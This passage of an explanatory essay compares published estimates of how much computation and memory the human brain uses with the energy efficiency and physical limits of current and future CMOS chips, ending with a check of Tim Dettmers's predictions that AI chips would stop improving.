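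A last check uses communication speed. AI Impacts, a research group, compared how fast signals travel between neurons with how fast supercomputers pass data. It then assumed that brains have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as supercomputers, which gave an estimate of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts little weight on this result because he did not examine it closely.

### Why Dettmers's estimate is a million times higher

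In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, Dettmers (2015) estimated that the brain performs about 10^21 FLOP/s. He noted that the fastest computer of 2013 reached about 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s in practical use, nearly two million times less. He concluded that a technological singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

Much of the difference comes from what Dettmers thinks happens inside a neuron. In Carlsmith's simplest model, a neuron adds up its inputs, but Dettmers thinks one neuron is very similar to a whole convolutional network, a many-layered design used to recognize images. In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* he also objects that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected brain-like computing power by 2020, relied on the neuroscience of 2005 and never updated his figures, although later discoveries had raised the estimate. Kurzweil did allow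 for some of this complexity, since his upper figure of 10^19 includes a thousand calculations per spike for what happens in dendrites.

Dendrites process the signals they carry to the cell body. Inputs that arrive together on the same branch can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and branches can produce their own spikes. In one experiment on rats, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

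Whether this means a program needs a lot of computation to imitate a neuron depends on how often it must recalculate the neuron. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that dendrites form a tree, so a neuron cannot have more branching points than inputs. Carlsmith gives an example with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up and applying one threshold function takes 1,010 FLOP if the function takes 10. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, takes 1,120. Even with a separate function for every input, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

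But this comparison assumes that the program already processes every input at each step. If it would otherwise do arithmetic only when a spike arrives, recalculating a hundred or a thousand branches every millisecond could multiply the total by a similar factor. That alone could raise Carlsmith's best guess from 10^15 to 10^17 or 10^18.

In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard reached a high estimate of 10^21 calculations a second by counting proteins, and not just neurons, as the brain's processors. The elaborate chemical reactions inside neurons help control learning, but they can affect behavior only by changing the signals that neurons send to other cells. Many of these reactions take seconds or minutes, so a program might be able to replace a great many of them with one slowly changing number.

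Dettmers's estimate also depends on the firing rate. According to one critic, he used 200 spikes a second. By Lennie's calculation, firing at about a fifteenth of that rate would already take more energy than the whole body uses. If the total is proportional to the rate, changing only the rate to one spike a second would reduce the estimate from 10^21 to 5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The original estimate, at 200 spikes a second, implies 5,000 to 50,000 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100.

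The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb expects estimates of the brain's computation to keep rising. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (Loeb 2015), he writes that futurologists compare the number of transistors on a chip with the number of neurons in a brain, while neuroscientists keep finding that each neuron is far more complex than a transistor. He compares this to the history of space travel, in which astronomers enlarged the known universe much faster than engineers improved rockets. He is surely right that there is more to discover. But a new discovery about neurons adds to the computation needed to copy a brain, and it may not add to the computation needed to do what a brain does. The analogy with space travel leaves out this possibility, because a traveler has to cover the whole distance.

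Even 10^21 FLOP/s is easier to reach than it was in 2015. About 250,000 Rubin GPUs running at their rated speeds could supply it in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 29,000 in 4-bit arithmetic. These counts don't account for the difficulty of making so many chips work together on one mind.

### A deep network in place of one neuron

The best experimental support for a figure near 10^21 came five years after Dettmers's essay, when David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London investigated how large an artificial network has to be to do what one cortical neuron does. They fed random signals into the 1,278 synaptic inputs of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell and recorded when it fired. Then they trained networks of various sizes to predict when it would fire from the same inputs.

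Matching the neuron's behavior closely required a network of seven layers, each with 128 channels. The network predicted the timing of spikes to the millisecond and accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the neuron's voltage. Carlsmith calculates that the network performs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions for each millisecond of activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would require 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

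The researchers traced most of the difficulty to the NMDA receptor, which lets in a current that depends on the voltage already in the dendrites. When they removed its effect from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This is good evidence that a pyramidal cell can do much more than a unit in an artificial network, which adds up its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold.

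The study is weaker evidence about how much computation a brain needs. The researchers called their network an upper limit and thought a much smaller one might do. They were also imitating another simulation, not a living cell, and their random inputs may not resemble those a neuron receives in a working brain. They tried to predict every spike exactly, although a brain's performance may depend only on how often its neurons fire, or on the average activity of large groups of them. In recordings from live animals, the activity of thousands of neighboring neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways.

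Carlsmith also warns against concluding that a neuron can do whatever the network can, since a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work even though predicting one takes a supercomputer. The researchers proposed testing this directly by teaching a living neuron a task that such a network can learn, like recognizing handwritten digits. Christiano is very skeptical that one cell could do that, but if it could, Carlsmith's usual range would look much too low.

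The experiment also provides some support for using simpler models of neurons. The network ran about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed simulation it replaced and gave nearly the same output. An estimate based on the simulation would have overstated the computation needed to reproduce the neuron's behavior by at least that factor.

### Simulating a calculator

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks all these estimates are too high because they count the computation needed to imitate neurons. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, compares two ways of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor and have the simulated calculator multiply them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude.

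The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly in software needed a 3-gigahertz computer, with a clock speed a thousand times as high. In the 1990s, less exact programs ran the same games well on 25-megahertz computers.

Carlsmith makes a similar point with a GPU. Suppose neuroscientists found a V100, an older NVIDIA chip, and estimated its computing power the way they estimate a brain's, by counting one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a billion ticks per second, so they would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That would be 200,000 times too high, because the chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s.

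Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count but uses the lower figures for synapses (10^14) and firing rate. At one FLOP per spike, this gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He then divides by perhaps another 100, assuming that engineers will understand the brain's learning methods and write them directly for silicon. He calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit, and gives a 75 percent chance that one good gaming computer of January 2023 could run an AI as inventive as von Neumann, once people had spent a few years improving the program. He has also disputed Dettmers's figure directly, and in a December 2025 note on *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* he wrote that he was more confident than ever in his analysis of that figure.

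The factor of 100 is a guess, as Byrnes says. The calculator example shows that imitating a machine's parts can take far more computation than doing its job, but a calculator is an especially favorable case because its designers made sure that all that mattered about a transistor was whether it was on or off. Nothing in evolution required the brain's computations to stay separate from its chemistry. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity, not by simplifying, so some of the brain's messy details may contribute to its computation. Nobody can be sure how much of the brain an engineer could leave out until someone builds a machine that does the same things.

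### How much does a brain remember?

Estimates of the brain's memory vary as widely as estimates of its speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses. Measurements in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, suggest that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, so one byte is a reasonable round figure if every synapse stores something different. At one byte each, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would store 100 to 1,000 trillion bytes, enough to fill the memory of about 350 to 3,500 Rubin GPUs.

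Byrnes thinks that the brain holds far less learned information than this. He supposes that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly stores information that language models also contain, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts about celebrities. From the size of these models, he estimates that this information would fit into about 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then store no more than about 100 billion bits (12 billion bytes), or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second, which he considers a rather high rate, would take 25 years to accumulate about that much.

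Byrnes argues that a brain might use a thousand synapses to store one bit because a synapse calculates as well as stores information. A computer can fetch one stored number for a thousand different calculations, but a brain needs a separate copy of the information where each calculation happens. For instance, the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the field of view, whereas an artificial network can learn this once and apply it everywhere.

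In June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word, Byrnes called his figure shaky and raised it about tenfold, to a trillion bits. He also admitted that he had confused the information a brain has usefully stored with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of many possibilities that turn out to be wrong, which takes space even if the final knowledge is compact.

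The higher figure, about 125 billion bytes, would not fit in the 16 billion bytes of memory that Byrnes assumed for a gaming computer, but it would fit in one Rubin GPU. The card he chose reads a trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it could read his original 12 billion bytes about 80 times a second. Reading a byte for every synapse would take at least 100 seconds per pass, even if the card could hold them all. Byrnes expects that most memories are inactive at any moment, because people often need a reminder before they recall something.

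Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI hardware, objected that using compressed memories takes extra computation. He thought training a human-level machine would take about a thousand GPUs, for their memory rather than their arithmetic. Byrnes disagreed but lowered his probabilities somewhat. Memory gives skeptics of current chips a more promising argument than arithmetic does. A single GPU already exceeds the most likely figure for the brain's arithmetic, but it has hundreds or thousands of times too little memory to store one byte per synapse.

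### Running a simulated brain

An alternative to these uncertain estimates is to simulate a brain on a computer and see how much computing power it takes, which people have tried. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain, using simple models of each cell. He did not have the 10,000 trillion bytes of memory needed to store the connections, so his program regenerated them at every step. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors.

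More recent simulations are much more detailed but cover smaller brains. In 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Their model had about 9 million neurons, each divided into several electrical compartments, and 26 billion synapses. The simulation ran about thirty times slower than a living brain. A human brain has nearly 4,000 times as many synapses, even by the lower estimate.

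Carlsmith puts Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than his high estimate for a human brain, but it could not simulate a mouse's brain activity in real time. A skeptic might take this as a sign that his estimates are too low, but the simulation calculates currents in millions of separate pieces of cells, and nobody claims that a machine must do this to act like a mouse. It is also hard to use a supercomputer's full rated speed on such a job, because the processors spend much of their time moving data.

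A brain simulation could run and still not be intelligent. A person's abilities depend on which neurons connect to which and how strongly, and no one has measured this for a whole human brain. Researchers fill in the missing connections from statistics, which reproduce typical patterns but not the specific connections in a person's brain. The resulting simulation may produce realistic waves of electrical activity without knowing or being able to do anything.

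The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their connections in 1986. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith in 2020 that no model yet captured even half of what its nervous system does. Any laptop could run 302 simple model neurons, but the researchers lacked data on how strong the connections are and how each cell responds. Their failure therefore provides little evidence about the limits of chips.

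Better data might not be enough either. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of their field on a simulated 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They could observe and alter every transistor, but the methods did not give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information. Even with complete data, neuroscientists could therefore misjudge which parts of a neuron a machine has to copy.

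### Could the brain do something no computer can?

All the estimates above assume that a sufficiently powerful digital computer could do what a brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects this. His argument starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that, for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that cannot be proved from those rules. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and so cannot be following any such set of rules, as a computer must.

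Most logicians and computer scientists do not accept the argument. Gödel's statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent, and a mathematician often cannot be sure that they are, especially when the rules are those that might govern her own thinking. People also make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs. A computer that reasoned as fallibly as a mathematician could also judge such statements to be true, and would usually be right.

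Penrose also needed a physical process that no computer could imitate. He and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it takes place in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. In their theory, parts of these tubes enter a quantum superposition, a combination of several states, which then collapses in a way that no program can calculate.

The usual reply is that superpositions in the brain would not last long enough to affect how neurons fire, because contact with the surroundings destroys them, a process called decoherence. Engineers often cool quantum computers close to absolute zero to prevent it, while the inside of a neuron is warm, wet and crowded. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 1999 that superpositions there would last between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds. Neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire, at least ten billion times as long. Hameroff and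 two colleagues disputed his assumptions in 2002 and calculated 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds instead. They argued that shielding and ordered water around the microtubules could extend this to tens of milliseconds, which would be long enough.

Penrose's theory requires a change to the known laws of physics as well as a long-lived superposition, because an ordinary computer can calculate anything that a quantum computer can, though it may take impractically long. If he were right, neither better transistors nor most of the alternative hardware that skeptics of present chips recommend would help.

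## How far can chips improve before physics stops them?

Unless Penrose is right, a powerful enough digital computer could do whatever a brain does. Energy largely determines how powerful chips can become. A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and cooling can remove only so much, so a chip that does more operations per joule can do more operations per second. Physics sets a minimum for the heat from a single step, which can be used to calculate a limit for a whole chip.

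### The least energy for a reliable switch

The Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least heat a device must release to erase one bit. Erasing a bit means forcing the device into a known state, such as 0, whatever state it was in before. Under the laws of physics, the information about its earlier state cannot disappear, so it passes into the surroundings as heat. The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, Takahashi puts this at 2.87 × 10^-21 joules.

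A transistor that used only the Landauer limit of energy per switch would make too many errors to be useful. It holds a bit behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion sometimes pushes the bit over. In the simplest model, the chance of an error at each switch is e^(-E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. If E is n times the Landauer limit, the chance is 1 in 2^n, so the transistor is wrong half the time at the limit and about once in a thousand switches at ten times the limit.

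Chips need far better odds than that. If a tenth of an H100's 80 billion transistors switch at each of its 1.83 billion ticks per second, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. A barrier 64 times the Landauer limit would then allow roughly one error a second, and a barrier 100 times the limit would allow less than one in a thousand years. Ho and colleagues accordingly assume that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. (They print 4 × 10^-21 joules for the minimum, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip hardly affects their result.)

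In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026), Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues put the practical floor slightly higher, at about 100 kT. That is 0.4 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules), or about 140 times the Landauer limit. They note that neural networks tolerate some errors and might therefore run below this floor.

According to their simulations, today's best transistor takes 30 to 50 attojoules to switch, around a hundred times the floor. Since that energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut it to about a twelfth. But voltage has barely fallen since Dennard scaling ended.

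### From one switch to one multiplication

Ho and colleagues used these figures to estimate the most operations per joule a CMOS chip could ever do. They chose operations on 4-bit numbers, the shortest that researchers had proposed for training neural networks, because operations on shorter numbers use less energy. The energy goes mainly into switching transistors and charging the wires between them.

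They estimated the energy the transistors use per operation by multiplying the energy per switch, which they put at 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, by the number of switches per operation. Their low estimate of 30 switches assumes a bare 4-bit multiplier, trimmed to 300 transistors, in which only a tenth switch in any one operation. Their high estimate of 3,000 assumes that control circuits make the design ten times as large and that nearly every transistor switches. Together, these ranges give 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule.

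A wire also takes energy to charge, in proportion to its capacitance and the square of the voltage:

energy per operation = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage².

The capacitance of chip wires has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Thinner wires have only slightly less capacitance and much more resistance, which slows the signal. Ho and colleagues allowed for at most a tenfold improvement. They expected the average wire to shrink from about 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190, and assumed one wire for each transistor that switches.

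The voltage was harder to settle. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage it carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved. Low voltages also slow circuits down, so more charge leaks away during each operation. Studies of multipliers and other circuits found that total energy was lowest at around 0.2 volts, while other researchers argue that working chips need at least 0.5. Ho and colleagues used a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The extremes of all these ranges give between about 2 × 10^13 and 10^19 operations per joule for the wires alone.

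Transistors also waste power by leaking current when they are off. If each leaked 10 billionths of an ampere, as some older designs did, the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts, most of the chip's 700-watt power rating. But FinFETs, a newer transistor shape, leak so much less that the total would be about a hundredth of a watt, so the estimate leaves leakage out.

Ho and colleagues combined random values from their ranges for transistors and wires, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. One standard deviation is a factor of about five either way, so the limit probably lies between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16. This spread comes from the ranges they chose, not from measurements, and the lower half is more likely if chips never run on 0.1 volts.

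Comparing the limit with the H100 required converting it from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers. The simplest multiplier for numbers four times as long needs about sixteen times as many gates, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 did about 1.4 × 10^12, so in 2023 chips could improve about 207-fold before reaching the central estimate. *GATE*, a 2025 model of how AI might affect the economy, still used a round figure of 5 × 10^15 from the same calculation.

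### How much room is left in 2026

The newest chips have used little of that room. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes a chip that does over 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second on 750 watts, or about 1.3 × 10^13 per joule. NVIDIA originally rated its Rubin GPU at 1,800 watts, but an unofficial report in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts it at 2,300. At that power, Rubin does about 1.5 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule. NVIDIA rates a whole 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of these GPUs nearly as high, at 1.4 × 10^13.

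| Chip | Operations per joule | Room left below the central limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207-fold |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^12 | 170-fold |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^13 | 310-fold |
| Maia 200, 4-bit | 1.3 × 10^13 | 350-fold |

On 16-bit numbers, Rubin is only about a quarter more efficient than the H100 and less efficient than Meta's MTIA chip, which reached 2.1 × 10^12 according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Most of Rubin's advantage comes from using shorter numbers. Designers cannot keep shortening them for long, because a number needs at least one bit.

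Chips appear to have more room to improve at 4 bits than at 16 because Ho and colleagues assume that a 4-bit operation takes a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one, while Rubin does only about nine times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones. If efficiency kept rising by 40 percent a year, the historical rate given in Epoch AI's title, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit in 15 to 17 years.

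Chips may well stop improving before they reach the physical limit. At today's 30 attojoules per switch, an operation that takes 300 switches uses 9,000 attojoules. That allows about 10^14 operations per joule, only seven times as many as Rubin, even if the wires used no energy. The rest of the improvement depends on transistors that switch at energies much closer to that of thermal noise.

Mamaluy and colleagues doubt that better digital switches will be enough. They want AI chips to use 1,000 to 100,000 attojoules per operation, including data movement, and calculate that even the most efficient 8-bit digital multiplier barely reaches the upper end of that range. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit corresponds to about 200 attojoules per operation, but that figure is for shorter numbers and assumes no access to main memory. Their 200-fold improvement is best understood as what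 perfect engineering might achieve.

### The energy cost of fetching numbers

Leaving out main memory makes a large difference. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number takes 80 picojoules, over 500 times the 0.15 that the arithmetic takes. If the chip uses each number n times after fetching it, the energy per operation is

0.15 + 80/n picojoules.

With n = 1, nearly all the energy goes into fetching. With n = 533, fetching and arithmetic use equal amounts, and with n = 10,000, fetching adds about 5 percent. The break-even point varies with the technology. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) reports that on an older generation of chips, one access to main memory used the energy of about 200 multiply-and-add steps, and one access to on-chip memory used the energy of 6.

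Neural networks multiply large tables of numbers, which lets a chip use each number it fetches many times. Suppose the chip loads a block of 100 by 100 numbers from each of two tables, or 20,000 numbers in all. Multiplying the blocks takes a million multiplications, or 50 for each number fetched. With blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, the ratio rises to 500. Larger blocks need more memory on the chip, which is one reason designers give that memory so much space.

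Reusing data is harder when a language model generates text. A chip serving many users at once can use each fetch of the weights for all of them, but each conversation also has its own stored data, which can't be shared and grows with the length of the text. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) measured the effect on an H100. (This Brooks is David Brooks of Harvard, not the roboticist.) The chip used about 1 picojoule per 16-bit operation when it reused its data heavily, and 10 to 1,000 times as much when it served only a few users.

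The energy needed to fetch data from memory can fall, but probably not by a factor of hundreds while memory and processor remain separate. Charging a chip wire at 0.7 volts takes about 0.1 picojoules per millimetre. Cannell puts the distance from a large GPU to its memory at about 3 centimetres, so the wire alone would use about 3 picojoules per bit. The stacked memory that Adiletta and colleagues studied uses 3.44 picojoules per bit. They propose smaller stacks with shorter internal wires, which would use 1.45 picojoules per bit. Ma and Patterson expect that putting the computing circuits into the base of the memory stack would cut the power by a factor of two or three.

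Keeping everything on one piece of silicon saves much more energy. Cerebras makes a processor from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that sending a byte 161 millimetres across this wafer took about 34,000 times less energy than sending it from one H100 to another. The wafer uses ordinary transistors, so this saving needs no new device. But the saving applies only to data that fits on the wafer, and Adiletta and colleagues note that a model with 70 billion weights needs four wafers. Ma and Patterson add that Cerebras later had to attach external memory.

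### The brain compared with the CMOS limit

Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. If the brain does that much computation on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The CMOS limit is about 94 times as high. Other estimates of the brain's computation give very different results.

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Operations per joule at 20 watts | Brain compared with Rubin at 4 bits | Brain compared with the CMOS limit |
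|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 30 times worse | 9,400 times worse |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 3 times better | 94 times worse |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 330 times better | about level |
| 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | 3.3 million times better | about 10,000 times better |

Whether CMOS can match the brain's efficiency therefore depends mostly on how much computation the brain performs. The CMOS limit is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, while the table's estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 100 million. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the limit could fall on either side of the brain's efficiency. If Dettmers's estimate of 10^21 is right, the limit would have to be wrong by several standard deviations for CMOS to catch up.

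But a brain that did 10^21 FLOP/s would be hard to explain. On 20 watts it could erase only about seven bits per operation, even if it worked at the Landauer limit and spent no extra energy on reliability. Nerves appear to be far less efficient than that. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel gives the example of the signal to kick a leg, which contains little information but takes far more energy than Landauer's principle requires. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert makes a similar point about a neuron that sends one bit along its axon.

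Even if the brain were 10,000 times more energy-efficient than the CMOS limit, a CMOS machine could still do 10^21 FLOP/s, but it would need at least 210 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts.

All these comparisons treat a 4-bit operation as equivalent to one of the operations in the brain estimate, which is a rough assumption. Synapses seem to store about 4.7 bits each, so 4 bits is a reasonable precision for their strengths. Other parts of a simulated neuron may need more bits. If every operation needed 16 bits, a chip at the limit would be only about 6 times as efficient as a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s, instead of 94 times.

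The brain does not literally perform FLOPs either. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out that Carlsmith estimated the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms, not an amount of computation in the brain that could be compared with a chip's. If a program could do the same tasks with fewer operations, the brain would look less efficient even though nothing about it had changed.

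### Heat, stacking and the speed of light

An H100 gives off up to 700 watts of heat from 814 square millimetres of silicon, or about 0.86 watts per square millimetre. By Cannell's figures, the brain's surface gives off about 0.001 watts per square millimetre.

Heat is the main obstacle to building chips upward. Stacking shortens the wires, but ten stacked H100s would produce 7,000 watts of heat and have hardly more surface to release it than one does. Ma and Patterson suggest running the computing layers slowly and at low voltage, which suits text generation because that task needs little arithmetic. In general, designers can stack more layers only if each layer uses less energy. If a layer used a hundredth as much, a hundred layers would give off as much heat as one does now.

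The speed of light limits how quickly distant parts of a machine can work together. In one tick of an H100's clock, light travels 16 centimetres in a vacuum, and signals in wires are slower. A processor the size of a room would therefore need more than one tick for any step that involved all its parts. Spreading components out to cool them or to reduce the capacitance of their wires also makes signals take longer to travel between them.

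Takahashi is right that the size of a machine limits how quickly it can respond, but this limit hardly matters for a machine that only has to think as fast as a person. The fastest nerve fibers carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal travels 10 centimetres in the thousandth of a second that a neuron takes to fire. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so even a very large data centre is small enough to keep up with a brain.

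### Reversible logic

Ho and colleagues' limit applies only to conventional digital chips. They left out analog, optical and magnetic devices, chips that compute inside their memory, and components such as carbon nanotubes. The most important omission for the physics is reversible logic, which avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing bits.

An ordinary AND gate loses information because an output of 0 can come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough extra output to recover the inputs. Saving energy in practice also requires a different way of moving charge. A conventional circuit charges a wire from the power supply and then drains it to ground, which wastes the energy. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually, recovers much of the charge, and loses less energy the more slowly it runs.

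Engineers can build reversible circuits from ordinary transistors, but Ho and colleagues warn that the circuits would need substantial redesign so that signals arrive in sync. They are also slower and need more parts. Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible computing for much of his career, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that designers must find the point where the energy saved outweighs this overhead. He estimates that the field has received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. Because funding has been so limited, the field's slow progress is weak evidence about whether reversible computing can work.

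### Are brains near a limit of their own?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that evolution has brought the brain close to the physical limits for a computer of its kind. If so, machines could match the brain's efficiency only near the end of conventional chip progress, and would have little room to surpass it.

He starts with the energy needed for a reliable bit, about 1 electronvolt, or some 56 times the Landauer limit. An unreliable bit needs about a tenth as much energy. He then treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each using the same energy to pass the bit on. This gives roughly 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimetre, close to measurements of real chip wires. By the same calculation, the brain's wiring would need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

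Cannell supposes that each synapse does something like an 8-bit multiplication with an analog signal, a current of many charged particles. The number of particles varies randomly by about its square root. An 8-bit signal has 256 levels, and distinguishing them requires random variation of no more than about one part in 256, which takes some 65,000 particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and again gets a total of 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain. He puts the brain's actual power budget at 10 watts and concludes that the brain is probably within a factor of ten or so of the limit.

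This would also explain why neurons are so slow. A machine with as many synapses as the brain and the same energy efficiency would use 10 watts at a thousand steps a second, but 10 megawatts at a billion steps a second.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit requires a high energy barrier, but a computer does not have to dissipate all of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication can also be digital, and erasing the bits involved in an 8-bit digital multiplication takes less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

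Cannell answered that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which do throw that energy away, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. His remaining claim is about the limits of known engineering methods rather than of thermodynamics, so a new method could overturn it.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell calculates that a brain a million times as efficient would have only about 1 electronvolt for each synaptic operation, too little for a conventional device to read a stored value, multiply and write the result. Both could be right, which would settle much of their disagreement, because Yudkowsky's claim is about what physics allows and Cannell's is about what conventional devices can do.

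*Resistive heat loss is not the same as heat loss* raises a separate objection to the wire model, that wires lose energy through electrical resistance, which is not the cost Landauer described. Cannell replies that any medium with thermal noise needs a certain energy per bit to be reliable. His figure agrees with the usual formula at today's voltages, but at 0.1 volts the formula gives about 0.002 picojoules per millimetre and he gives 0.01, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

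Ho and colleagues' limit offers another check, because it too covers only conventional chips. Cannell's later figures of 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts come to 10^13 operations per joule. The CMOS limit for 8-bit arithmetic would be about 10^15 per joule, a hundred times higher. For arithmetic alone, that seems to leave far more room for improvement than he allows, but a synapse also stores the number it uses. The brain uses about 0.1 picojoules for each of these operations, including memory, while a chip uses about 40 picojoules just to fetch an 8-bit number from main memory. The brain's energy efficiency therefore looks easy to beat in arithmetic but very hard to beat in memory.

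Cannell estimates that moving 10^15 bits of synaptic strengths 3 centimetres from memory would take about 3,000 joules, so a machine running a single mind would need 300 kilowatts to do this a hundred times a second. A program that read only the synapses that had just received a spike would need perhaps a hundredth of that power, if it could find them efficiently. Running many copies of the same mind together would also reduce the power needed per copy, because the copies can share each reading of the synaptic strengths.

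For this reason Cannell does not conclude that GPUs are inadequate. He estimates that, if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, about a thousand early-2020s GPUs could hold one brain-sized network and run about a thousand copies at once, on roughly a kilowatt each.

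## Have AI chips already stopped improving?

Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could become about two hundred times more efficient before reaching their physical limit. Engineers may never achieve much of that gain, and Tim Dettmers thinks they have already run out of useful improvements. Several of his claims include dates or amounts, so we can check them against the chips and models released since.

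### The forum comment

The earliest of these claims are in the comment, posted under the name tim_dettmers, where he called AGI impossible with classical computers. He mentions writing about the subject five years earlier, presumably in his 2015 essay on the brain, which would date the comment to about 2020. He was then a doctoral student working on very large language models.

Dettmers listed several physical limits. No part of a chip can be smaller than an atom, and a given area can give off only so much heat. Manufacturers get more defects as they print smaller structures. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and on-chip memory gets slower as it gets larger. He thought chips would reach all of these limits within a couple of years, and that AI models would not improve much after that.

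He thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic. Designs that scale better, such as mixtures of experts, which send each input through only a few of a network's many parts, might add one or two more. After that, he saw no way forward except quantum computers, and he put the chance of AGI at zero if they had not produced it by about 2037. These predictions applied only to his strict definition of AGI, which allows no silly mistakes.

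Dettmers did not say how he measured capability. If he meant the computation used to train a leading model, growth has already reached the limit he forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), that computation has grown about four orders of magnitude (10,000-fold) since 2020 and is still growing fivefold a year. If he meant the speed of a single chip, his forecast looks much better. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Rubin can do about 110 times as many, if we count its 4-bit operations, and uses nearly six times the power.

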